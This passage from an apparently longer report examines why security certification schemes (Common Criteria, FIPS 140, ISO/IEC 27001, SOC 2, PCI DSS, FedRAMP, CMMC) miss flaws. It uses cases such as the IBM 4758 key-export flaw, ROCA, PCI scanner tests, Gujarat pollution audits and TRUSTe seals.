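The IBM 4758, a module that banks used to store their encryption keys, was properly evaluated, but its security failed for a different reason. It passed FIPS 140 at level 4, the highest, after a stringent examination of its tamper resistance, which included layers of wire mesh, epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation covered only the hardware and core software, not the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the software that controlled which operations a bank employee could have the module perform with the keys.

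The CCA had a sensible rule for moving keys between modules. An employee could export the important keys, which were 112-bit keys for the triple-DES cipher, only if they were encrypted under another 112-bit key. The module also handled older 56-bit keys for compatibility, but it did not allow a 112-bit key to be exported under one, because computers could already break 56-bit keys by trying every possibility.

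A 112-bit key consisted of two 56-bit halves, and the CCA did not check that the two halves belonged together. An attacker with access to the module could use this in three steps:

1. Ask the module to generate two 56-bit keys, and find their values by brute force. This took two days in 2001.
2. Join them as the left and right halves of a 112-bit key, which the module would accept as strong.
3. Export the bank's other 112-bit keys under this key and decrypt them.

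An attacker can search for the two halves of the 112-bit key separately, without touching the mesh or the sensors. This takes at most 2 × 2^56, or 2^57, guesses, about 36 quadrillion times fewer than the 2^112 it could take to search for the whole key at once.

To find this, the evaluators would have had to test the software that banks used with the hardware, because more testing of the hardware alone would not have revealed it. The Ware task force had warned in 1970 about combining certified and uncertified parts, and had wanted a second certification after installation to catch such problems. Murdoch and colleagues point out that FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria provide only design certification, which comes before installation.

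Two certified parts can also make an insecure product. Janovsky and colleagues describe the Athena IDProtect smart card, which used a cryptographic library from Atmel. The card and the library each had a Common Criteria certificate. The library offered secure and fast versions of the same operations, and the fast versions had no protection against an attacker who measures the chip's power use. The card's developers probably used the fast versions by mistake, which left the card open to Minerva, a timing attack that could recover private keys.

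### ROCA and EUCLEAK

ROCA, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2017, was within the scope of the evaluations that missed it. The flaw was in an Infineon software library that generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and the method is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. Infineon's library chose primes with a particular structure, which made them far easier to work out. According to *ROCA*, a web page by CRoCS, the Czech research centre that discovered the flaw, affected devices had been passing both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria evaluations at EAL 5 or above since at least 2012.

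cr.yp.to (2017), a cryptography blog, reported the computing cost. One processor core could break a 1024-bit key in less than three months. A 2048-bit key would take about 141 years on one core of a common Intel processor, which sounds safe. But the work can be divided, so 1,000 rented cores would need about 51 days. An attack-potential score that counted only the time on a single machine would be badly wrong.

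The number of evaluations that missed the flaw is harder to establish. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to it and found another 119 that referred to those 16. A plain text search for the library's version number found 32. These certificate counts don't measure how many evaluations failed, because a laboratory that evaluates a smart card can rely on the existing certificate for the chip inside it. One missed flaw in the chip can therefore lead to many certificates. The flaw got through more than one national scheme, since both German and French certificates covered affected products.

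Reusing certificates also made the damage difficult to trace. A June 2017 notice to all EU members named two affected card products. Estonia's identity cards contained a different chip with the same library, and the government did not learn that they were vulnerable until early September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with the cards.

Infineon's defence was that the attack used new mathematics. Flaherty, in *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*, quotes a statement that researchers had told the company in February 2017 how "new advanced mathematical methods" could exploit its fast key-generation method. This is reasonable, since evaluators cannot try a method that nobody has invented. But people could recognise affected keys from statistical patterns in the public key alone. An expert who examined a large sample of the library's keys might have noticed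 and objected to the structure, even without knowing how to exploit it.

EUCLEAK, disclosed in 2024, is a side-channel flaw, meaning that a chip leaks secrets through physical traces such as timing or electromagnetic emissions. An attacker could use it to copy the secret key from a security token and forge the owner's digital signature. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by the German office apparently had the flaw and needed new certificates because they met the security criteria only with updated software. The criteria therefore covered this kind of weakness, unlike the CCA flaw in the IBM module. The number of recertified products would not show how many evaluations had missed the flaw, for the same reason as with ROCA.

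These two cases show that required testing can miss serious flaws for years, even in smart-card chips, which receive some of the most demanding attack tests in commercial certification. They do not show that the testing is useless. In 2021 researchers broke the chip in Google's Titan security key, also through a side channel. Janovsky and colleagues quote them as saying that it is usually very hard to attack a commercial chip of this type from outside. The researchers practised instead on a related smart card that they could control more fully, which they found with the help of public certification reports. Expert testing had probably removed the easier ways to attack the Titan chip.

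### Fixed profiles in America, expert attacks on smart cards

The United States has moved away from high assurance levels. The National Information Assurance Partnership, which runs the US scheme, has retired EALs and now requires "exact conformance" to a protection profile. Every firewall must meet the same requirements and undergo the same prescribed tests, and its vendor cannot add to them or leave any out. The 2022 revision of the Common Criteria added exact conformance to the international standard.

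Fixed profiles let buyers compare two certified firewalls, which was difficult when each vendor wrote its own claims. They also give the vendor less room to leave out an awkward feature, and the laboratory less freedom to do an easy job for a paying client. Patel stresses this freedom in his account of vulnerability analysis. The scheme can prescribe functional tests step by step, but it cannot prescribe how to find an unknown flaw. How deeply an evaluator searches therefore depends on their skill and remaining time, and on the laboratory, which wants the vendor to come back.

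The drawback is that the scheme assumes a weak attacker. It requires only a search for known problems and some attempts to exploit them, but a buyer who hears that a certified firewall has passed penetration testing may imagine experts working on it for weeks. Patel argues that schemes have to limit the search somehow. He advises vendors whose products face stronger attackers to pay for deeper adversarial testing separately. That testing would not be part of the certificate, so a vendor has less reason to buy it unless customers ask for it. Patel qualifies his criticism by saying that vulnerability analysis is the part of evaluation furthest from his own work.

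The prescribed tests also check requirements mostly one at a time. A firewall might pass one test for resuming interrupted connections and another for rejecting revoked credentials, yet accept a revoked credential when it resumes a connection. No test in the profile covers that combination, and a search of public vulnerability reports is unlikely to reveal the flaw in a new product.

Smart cards kept expert attack testing, probably because of how people use them. While a firewall sits in its owner's building, an attacker can have a bank card or passport for months and examine it with any laboratory equipment he can afford. The keys inside may be valuable enough to justify the effort. The EU's rules for digital identity wallets, as published by Lexaris, reflect similar reasoning about the hardware that protects a wallet's keys. They call for evaluation at EAL 4 with vulnerability analysis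 comparable to AVA_VAN level 5, to protect what they term critical assets. This combines mid-level requirements for documents and development practices with the strongest attack testing.

The EU's current scheme bases its assurance levels on the depth of attack testing. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EUCC, a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, and the latest consolidated text dates from 29 December 2025. Certificates are issued at one of two assurance levels, "substantial" or "high", which correspond to levels 1–2 and 3–5 of AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria's scale for vulnerability analysis. Even the lower level includes vulnerability analysis, so a vendor cannot get an EUCC certificate on design documents alone.

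The vendor still proposes the level. Under a recital to the regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the applicant should document the product's intended use and its risks so that the certifying body can judge whether the level is suitable. This gives the certifier grounds to object if a vendor wants a cheap evaluation for a product that will face skilled attackers. Buyers still need to check the AVA_VAN level, since two products certified as "high" may be two levels apart.

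### Counting flaws in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable. They matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, most of them no longer active, with the National Vulnerability Database, an American catalogue of publicly reported flaws, and found at least one reported vulnerability for 362, or about 7%.

The true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to a product in the database, and 362 is more than half of those. But the database lists products to record their flaws, so the matched products are likely to be worse than average. A manual check of 100 matched certificates found that 89% of the matches were correct.

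About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Even the lowest level of vulnerability analysis includes a search for known flaws, but the researchers could not tell whether the vendor had already fixed a flaw in the certified version, or whether the affected part lay outside the security target. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the share that laboratories missed by failing to look up known flaws.

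The researchers also read 25 maintenance updates, which let a vendor make minor changes without a full new evaluation. One fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the certificate was issued. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Several treated a vulnerability as out of scope, with the reasons given only in a confidential report.

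Products that underwent more demanding vulnerability analysis had less severe flaws on average, but hardly fewer of them. The rank correlation between the level of analysis (AVA_VAN) and average severity was −0.34, where −1 would mean that severity always fell as the level rose. The correlation between level and number of flaws was only −0.08. Attack testing would produce this pattern if it removed the worst problems and left many minor ones.

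But the scope of configuration management, which concerns how the vendor keeps track of the product's parts and versions, correlated just as strongly with severity (−0.35). Vendors usually meet these requirements together, because a higher EAL raises several of them at once, so the data cannot separate the effect of attack testing from the effect of good records. The analysis also excluded smart cards, because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. It therefore reveals little about the products that undergo the hardest attack tests.

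## 1990 to 2026: certifying organisations by their controls

A product certificate gives a buyer little information about the company that runs the product. A payroll firm might install a certified firewall and still leave former employees' passwords active. In the early 1990s, according to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, Britain's Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) asked the Commercial Computer Security Centre for both criteria to judge products and a code of good security practice. The request for criteria led to the European product criteria that the Common Criteria later replaced, and the request for a code led to ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for how an organisation manages information security.

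### A British code modelled on quality management

The DTI drew up the code in 1993 with Shell, several major banks and other companies. *Information Security Standards* notes that people regarded these firms' security as highly developed, so the code probably reflected what large, careful companies already did. The British Standards Institution (also BSI, unrelated to the German certifier) published it as BS 7799 in February 1995. Intertek Inform, a seller of standards, lists its stated purpose as giving organisations confidence in dealing with one another and a common basis for managing security.

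A company could follow these recommendations, but according to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*, no formal certificate existed at first. In 1998 BSI added a second part that specified the management system a company had to run, which gave auditors requirements to audit against.

Security certification was modelled on ISO 9000, a family of quality-management standards. An ISO 9000 auditor checks that a factory has consistent procedures and follows them, but does not test the goods. BSI's *Information Security* (2002) drew this comparison, presenting security certification as a way to expect consistent management from different organisations. That year BSI also revised the second part of its security standard around Plan-Do-Check-Act, a cycle from quality assurance, according to Packt's *ISO 27001's origin*. The second part became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.

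The DTI had tried to create a more demanding certificate, called c:cure. *Resistance and power in a security certification scheme* (Silva, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs its history from documents and 14 interviews. The scheme competed with a cheaper generic certificate for the same standard. For the generic certificate, an accreditor approved the certification body but not its individual auditors, while c:cure also required every auditor to pass a personal assessment.

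The DTI put £1 million into the project. It hoped for 20 to 30 certificates in the first year and 60 in the second. The scheme issued three in 1999 and had issued only ten in total by July 2000. Its steering committee closed it that October.

One bottleneck was a shortage of auditors. Only 11 had qualified by November 1999, four of them provisionally. One consultant recalled that an ISO 9000 auditor on his interview panel could not understand why he would not name his clients, which his contracts forbade him to do. Another consultant put the cost to a company at £3,000 to £5,000 and said that senior managers saw little reason to pay it. BSI was in an awkward position because one of its units managed c:cure while the institution itself sold the cheaper certificate.

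Silva and colleagues conclude that a more technically rigorous certificate could not beat a cheaper one unless the government forced companies to buy it. Their evidence only partly supports this, because many companies wanted neither certificate. A security chief at a bank said his company didn't need to ask partners for one because its contracts already gave it the right to audit them. In a 1998 survey of 1,000 organisations, only 25% had heard of BS 7799. c:cure offered better auditors but did not include attacks on the client's systems, so its failure is not direct evidence that buyers would refuse to pay for an attack test.

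### What an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor checks

If the payroll firm wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, it first writes a scope statement, which may cover the whole company or only the team that runs the payroll system. It then assesses the risks within that scope and decides how to treat each one.

The firm then compares its choices with a list of controls in an annex to the standard. Hicomply's *The History and Evolution of ISO 27001* puts the number in the 2022 edition at 93, although the companion guidance implies hundreds of more detailed ones, according to ISO27001security. In a statement of applicability, the firm lists the controls it needs and gives a reason for each one it leaves out. For example, a firm with no software developers could exclude the control on secure coding.

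The certification body's auditors usually start with the documents, to see whether the system is ready for a full audit. They then interview staff and sample records. If the firm says managers review access rights every quarter, an auditor might ask for the last four reviews and check whether staff removed the accounts that managers had rejected.

A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. One late access review would probably be a minor one, and the firm could get its certificate with a plan to correct the cause. If nobody had reviewed access at all, the auditors could call it major and withhold the certificate until the firm fixed it. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller surveillance audits in between. Customers see the scope but usually not the list of nonconformities.

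ISO/IEC 27001 does not explicitly require a penetration test. It calls for the firm to manage technical vulnerabilities, but lets the firm choose the method based on its risk assessment. If the firm's procedures call for a yearly test, the auditor can ask for the report and for evidence that someone acted on it. But a serious flaw in that report does not necessarily prevent certification if managers have assessed and accepted the risk. ISO/IEC 42001, the later standard for managing AI, has the same management-system structure.

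### From financial audits to SOC 2

American companies more often show customers a SOC 2 report, which grew out of financial auditing. Outsourcing had complicated those audits. If a health insurer hired another company to process its claims, the claims costs still appeared in the insurer's accounts, and the insurer's auditor had to know whether those costs were right. A processor with 50 such clients might get requests to visit from 50 auditors.

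To solve this, the processor hired one accountant to examine its controls and write a report for all the other auditors. American accountants had a standard for such reports by 1982, and replaced it in 1992 with Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70, or SAS 70. Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010) describes such a report as mainly a communication between auditors. The reports covered controls that affected clients' financial statements, and the standard did not apply to security or privacy.

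Companies used SAS 70 reports for security anyway. Zeltser, a security writer, traces the demand to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after which public companies needed evidence that their suppliers' controls worked. Suppliers began to call themselves "SAS 70 certified", though no such certification existed. The research firm Gartner called the misuse "deceptive and harmful". The reports also had no standard set of controls. ISACA's *Understanding the New SOC Reports* points out that each supplier's managers chose which controls the accountant would examine, and might miss a critical one.

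In 2011 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 to meet this demand properly. The accountant now measures the supplier's controls against common criteria in up to five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Managers still decide which services and areas the report covers, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011). They also choose between two types of report. In type 1, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the managers describe the system fairly and whether the controls are suitably designed. Type 2 adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period. Managers also choose the period, which had no generally accepted minimum when SOC 2 began.

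Suppose the payroll firm orders a type 2 report covering six months, and one of its controls is to close a departing employee's account within a day. Sixty people left in that period. The auditor picks 25 of them at random, compares the date each person left with the date their account closed, and finds one exception, an account that stayed open for a week. The auditor lists the exception in the report, may look for a reason, and considers whether other controls reduced the risk. If the firm still met the criterion, the auditor can give a clean opinion. If not, the auditor qualifies the opinion by stating where the controls fell short. Another sample of 25 might have missed the late account, just as a sample of the hospital's log-review sheets could miss skipped reviews.

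Customers can learn more from this report than from an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, because it describes each test and its result. But these tests check whether a control operated, and a customer could easily mistake a long list of them for a list of attacks. In the example, nobody tried to log in with a former employee's password. The AICPA's guidance mentions penetration testing as one way a company might evaluate its controls, but doesn't require it.

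The report's reliability also depends on the auditor's independence, which is at issue in a dispute over Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver published what the writer described as leaked audit reports. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations include audit conclusions written before the observation period ended and controls marked effective without evidence. Delve denies the allegations, saying that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what the writer called pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

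The allegations remain unproven. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* described the situation as still unfolding and suggested that such practices, if they occurred, were not the norm. It advised customers to find out who performed an audit and whether they had a conflict of interest, and to be curious when a report on a large number of companies shows no incidents.

### Which schemes require an attack

Other schemes differ in how much testing they add to the records. The card brands require shops and banks to follow PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. American federal agencies use the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue of controls under FISMA, the federal information-security law. A senior official must authorise each system before it operates, much as the Ware task force's "responsible authority" would have done. FedRAMP applies the same catalogue to cloud services that agencies buy.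 CMMC covers defence contractors, and Cyber Essentials is a British scheme for basic protections such as software updates and access control.

| Scheme and version | Penetration or red-team test required? | How often, and by whom | Can the result block certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Not explicitly | The organisation decides | Only if it shows a failure to manage risk |
| SOC 2 (2017 criteria) | No | Management decides | There is no pass mark, but the auditor can qualify the opinion |
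| PCI DSS 4.0.1 (2024) | Yes, but not for merchants on the shortest questionnaire | Yearly and after significant changes, by an independent tester who may be on staff | Yes, the organisation must fix exploitable flaws and retest |
| NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5 | Only in the baseline for high-impact systems | The agency sets the interval and uses an independent tester | The authorising official can refuse or accept the risk |
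| FedRAMP, Revision 5 baselines (2023) | Yes at Moderate and High, including a red-team exercise | Penetration test at least yearly, by an accredited outside assessor | The authorising official can refuse or accept the risk |
| CMMC 2.0, Levels 1 and 2 | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| CMMC 2.0, Level 3 | Penetration test | Yearly and after significant security changes, by experts the contractor chooses | Assessors can find the requirement unmet |
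| Cyber Essentials | No, a questionnaire only | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | No, but an assessor scans and checks a sample of devices | Yearly, by an outside assessor | Yes, if the devices fail the checks |

PCI DSS comes closest to making a successful attack count against the organisation, because the organisation must fix the flaw and pass a retest. Under the federal schemes, an official can weigh the same flaw against the agency's need for the system and authorise the system anyway. This is sometimes reasonable, since a flaw may be hard to reach or the system urgently needed, but an authorised system may therefore have failed its test. Financial regulators in several countries go further and require threat-led penetration tests of important firms.

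Both of the large American schemes have changed since 2025. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x, which aims to replace much of the written description of controls with automated checks. For example, a cloud provider could use an automated check to show that every administrator account has multi-factor authentication, instead of writing that its policy requires it. Such a check can cover every account and run every day, while an auditor's sample covers a few accounts once a year. But it still confirms that a particular setting is in place and does not search for other ways an attacker could get in.

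CMMC has moved towards outside assessment of defence contractors that handle sensitive information, who previously usually vouched for their own compliance. From 10 November 2025 the Defense Department could require CMMC levels in new contracts. It scheduled a second phase for a year later, when many Level 2 contracts would begin to require a certificate from an outside assessor. This should make it harder for contractors to claim controls they do not have, but it does not add an attack test at Level 2. Assessors at that level check 110 requirements through documents, interviews and demonstrations.

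### Six scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

PCI DSS also requires regular scans, automated searches run from outside to find known weaknesses. Under the version in force in 2019, every merchant had to complete a questionnaire and pass a scan each quarter. Only merchants with more than six million card transactions a year, and some with more than one million, needed an on-site audit, so the scan was the only outside check for most online shops.

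Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanning services directly. They built an online shop from real e-commerce software and planted 35 flaws in it. Six, such as storing customers' card security codes in the database, could not be seen from outside. The other 29 were within the scanners' scope, and card industry rules required a merchant to fix 26 of them before passing.

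The researchers used six commercial services, four of which the card industry's standards council had approved. Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what that service required and had it rescan until the shop passed.

All six services certified a shop with serious flaws. The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and passed the shop with seven unfixed. The worst, which was not on the approved list, found seven and required only three repairs. None detected that the shop let customers send passwords over an unencrypted connection, and none found either of the two places where an attacker could inject database commands through a login page.

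All six services detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which the scanning guidelines treated as an automatic failure. Only two required the researchers to block those connections, while the other four listed the flaw as minor or informational. These services needed stricter rules for passing a shop as well as better detection.

Two of the services shared a scanning system that missed the injection flaws, even though it sent about 147,000 requests over more than three hours and some of them attempted injection attacks. Automated tools often fail to find the right page or to recognise that an attack has worked. One service also wrongly flagged the shop's currency menu, so the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to get their certificate.

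Merchants choose their own scanning service, so they have reason to prefer a lenient one, as vendors do when choosing an evaluation laboratory. eWeek's *Security Experts* reported in 2007 that some customers of Jeremiah Grossman's firm, one of 135 approved scanning vendors, disputed the severity of flaws because they needed to pass, and that the firm sent them to another vendor it thought would pass them. This is one executive's account, but it is consistent with merchants' incentives.

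The researchers next looked at 1,203 live websites that took card payments. They could run only 17 low-risk checks, because a full attack might have disrupted a working shop. Even so, 1,031 sites (86%) had at least one flaw that should have made them fail a scan. The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed one, since banks require it, but could not confirm this for each site.

The 86% figure overstates how exposed the sites were. The most common of these flaws, on 760 sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from other companies' servers. To exploit it, an attacker would first have to tamper with one of those scripts. More immediate dangers were less common. The researchers found that 169 sites (14%) sent sensitive information without encryption and 112 (9%) had a vulnerable version of a remote-access program.

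Other results from the live sites favour certification. Every service had made the researchers remove the test shop's default database password and stop visitors from browsing its file directories, and neither flaw turned up on any of the 1,203 sites. A risky web-server setting, which every service had also made them fix, appeared on only 43 sites (4%). The unencrypted connections that no service had caught were on 14% of the sites, and the missing script check, which only one service had made them fix, was on 63%. Merchants may have fixed what the scans required and left much of the rest. Safer default settings in common software could also explain part of this, and the gentle checks may have missed some open directories.

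## Why control records displace tests

The most familiar explanation for weak certification, and the one with the best evidence, is that the audited party pays the auditor. Checking records also usually costs less than attacking systems, two auditors are more likely to agree about a record than about an attack, and skilled attackers are scarce. Managers may not want a written account of their own flaws, and buyers may only want to know whether a product passed. Some of these causes explain less than they seem to.

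### Factories that paid their auditors

The clearest evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, a High Court order required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, though the rules included safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row.

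Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements and making up the numbers, so some of the test results the regulator received did not come from tests.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half the plants under a new arrangement with four parts:

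- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool. In the first year the fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

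Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old arrangement. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks, and honest measurements would not have clustered there so heavily.

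Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than was found in the re-checks. The new arrangement cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new arrangement, where 39% of the particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

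Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) about six months after the last audits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

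The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement. Capping the top 1% of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

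The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, re-checks or accuracy bonuses, because the treated plants got them as a package. The bonuses started a year after the rest, and reported pollution jumped at that point, which suggests that they had a separate effect, but their timing was not random. The researchers also expected some parts to fail alone. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and report no more accurately, and re-checks would have done little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. The experiment therefore does not show that the central pool would work alone.

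Payment by the audited party explains why examiners are lenient better than it explains why schemes choose records over tests. The Gujarat auditors studied by Duflo and colleagues were supposed to be running tests. Their clients' money corrupted the results, and it could presumably corrupt a review of records just as easily. Smart-card vendors also choose and pay their laboratories, yet smart-card certification has kept expert attacks. Government evaluators, by contrast, carried out the Orange Book evaluations, most of which required no penetration test. Duflo and colleagues also caution that their results may not carry over to other sectors.

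### Website seals that attracted the wrong sites

In the 2000s, TRUSTe certified how websites handled visitors' personal information, and site owners displayed its seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It charged up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from applicants it rejected.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the seals with the results of SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites directly. SiteAdvisor's software entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer and checked for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, covered about half a million popular sites. He made the same comparison for seals from BBBOnLine, a smaller rival certifier.

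| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In symbols, with S for a seal, T for a trustworthy site and U for an untrustworthy one, the condition is:

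P(S | T) > P(S | U)

TRUSTe's seal did not meet this condition. Of the 516,183 trustworthy sites, 874 (0.17%) had the seal, compared with 50 (0.38%) of the 13,198 untrustworthy sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

Economists call this adverse selection, which happens when an offer appeals most to the people it suits least. A swindler gains more from a reassuring logo than an owner whose site already has a good name, and will get one if the certifier checks little. The result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

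TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make at least one change first. Its standards covered consent to the use of personal information but did not restrict how many emails a site sent or what software it offered, so a site could meet every TRUSTe rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, argued that most users would side with SiteAdvisor when the two disagreed. He is probably right, but this makes the study better evidence that the seal misled visitors than that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules.

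BBBOnLine, like Britain's c:cure, was the stricter scheme and stayed small. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and BBBOnLine evaluated them in detail. Its members did better in SiteAdvisor's tests, although with only three failures the difference was not statistically significant. It had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

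Buyers should eventually learn to ignore a worthless seal, and then nobody would pay for it. Edelman suggests that buyers learn slowly, so later members benefit from the reputation of respectable early ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The trend is approximate because Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

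### Cost, agreement and the supply of testers

SiteAdvisor's work also shows that tests can scale. Its software tested hundreds of thousands of sites, while TRUSTe had about 1,500 members. Testing can be cheap when one automated procedure works on every target, but expert attacks require much more labour. Weissman recommended up to 24 person-months for a penetration test. At that maximum, a certifier that tested 1,000 companies a year would need 2,000 full-time testers. Cost therefore pushes schemes towards automated scans as well as records, but scans can miss serious flaws, as they did in the deliberately flawed online shop.

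Low pay explains part of the shortage of testers. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat experiment than it could use, because the fee was high for that market. But sampling factory waste water is routine work, and higher fees will not quickly produce more people who can break into a smart-card chip. Scarce expertise hinders any demanding examination, including a demanding review of records. c:cure, whose auditors reviewed management systems, also ran short of qualified people.

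Certifiers also need decisions they can defend to a disappointed client. Two auditors checking the same log-review sheet should agree on whether a supervisor signed it, but two teams attacking the same system may find different flaws. The six scanning services disagreed widely about the same test shop. They were mostly automated tools, so their disagreement is only indirect evidence about human teams, whose results may vary even more.

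But auditors who take samples can disagree as well. At the payroll firm, 60 people left and one account stayed open too long. An auditor who checks 25 of the 60 has a 25/60 chance, about 42%, of picking that account. If two auditors draw their samples separately, the chance that one finds the exception and the other does not is:

2 × (25/60) × (35/60) ≈ 0.49

Two auditors who disagree about a control record can easily settle the matter by opening the same file. If an attack team gets in, it can show another team how. It is much harder to tell whether a team that found nothing was thorough.

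The Gujarat re-checks avoided this problem because the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. A consistently large gap between their readings and the auditor's therefore counted against the auditor. In security, a second team's discovery of a new flaw does not show that the first team was careless.

One solution is to plant flaws and see whether testers report them, as the researchers did with the online shop. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which whoever hires an inspector changes conditions at random and checks whether the inspector reports the change. Certifiers could use planted flaws to compare testers, although a team that finds the planted flaws may still miss an unfamiliar one.

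### Lawsuits and pass marks

A report of a successful test attack is evidence that managers knew about a flaw. If they don't fix it and an intruder later exploits it, a customer's lawyer could cite the report to argue that the managers were negligent. Managers have a reason to prefer an audit of records, because they cannot be accused of ignoring the findings of a test they never commissioned.

It is unclear how often this reason is decisive. Records can also be awkward in court, for example if a risk assessment shows that a manager accepted a known danger. Where the law requires a test, not running one could count against the company.

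There is better evidence that certifiers themselves fear liability. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman notes that a guarantee would expose a certifier to higher checking costs, substantial liability when a certified site misbehaved, or both. He suggests that courts might hold certifiers liable for negligence, so that a wrong certificate would cost them money.

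Detailed test findings stayed confidential under both the Orange Book and the Common Criteria. This secrecy is weak evidence that vendors feared bad results would be used against them in lawsuits, because vendors also have reason to hide flaws from attackers.

The wish for a simple yes or no does not clearly favour records over tests either, because smart-card certification gives buyers that answer after experts attack the card. Certifiers may also have their own reasons to like simple answers. Edelman cites a theoretical result that, under general conditions, a certifier prefers to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimum.

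A certificate that shows only that a product passed can discourage adversarial testing. If two products have the same certificate but experts attacked only one of them, a buyer who sees only the certificate has no reason to pay more for the product that was attacked. Its vendor then has less reason to pay for such testing next time.

### The case for rules about planning

So far, this section has described records as a poor substitute for tests. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, give a reason to choose them deliberately. A government can tell firms what equipment to use, which works reasonably well when firms are alike and their technology is stable. It can instead set a required result, such as a maximum level of pollution, if it can measure that result easily. When firms differ, technology changes and results are hard to measure, the government may do better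 to make each firm analyse its own hazards, write a plan and keep records of following it, because the firm usually knows more than the regulator about what could go wrong.

American meat inspection is one example. Inspectors looked at carcasses and smelled them, which was a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at every stage of production, choose the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, and record whether they stayed within it. A sausage factory and a chicken plant would have quite different plans.

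Computer security seems to meet the same conditions. The hospital and the payroll firm run different software and change it often, and nobody can directly measure the chance of a serious break-in next year. A standard attack test would soon be out of date.

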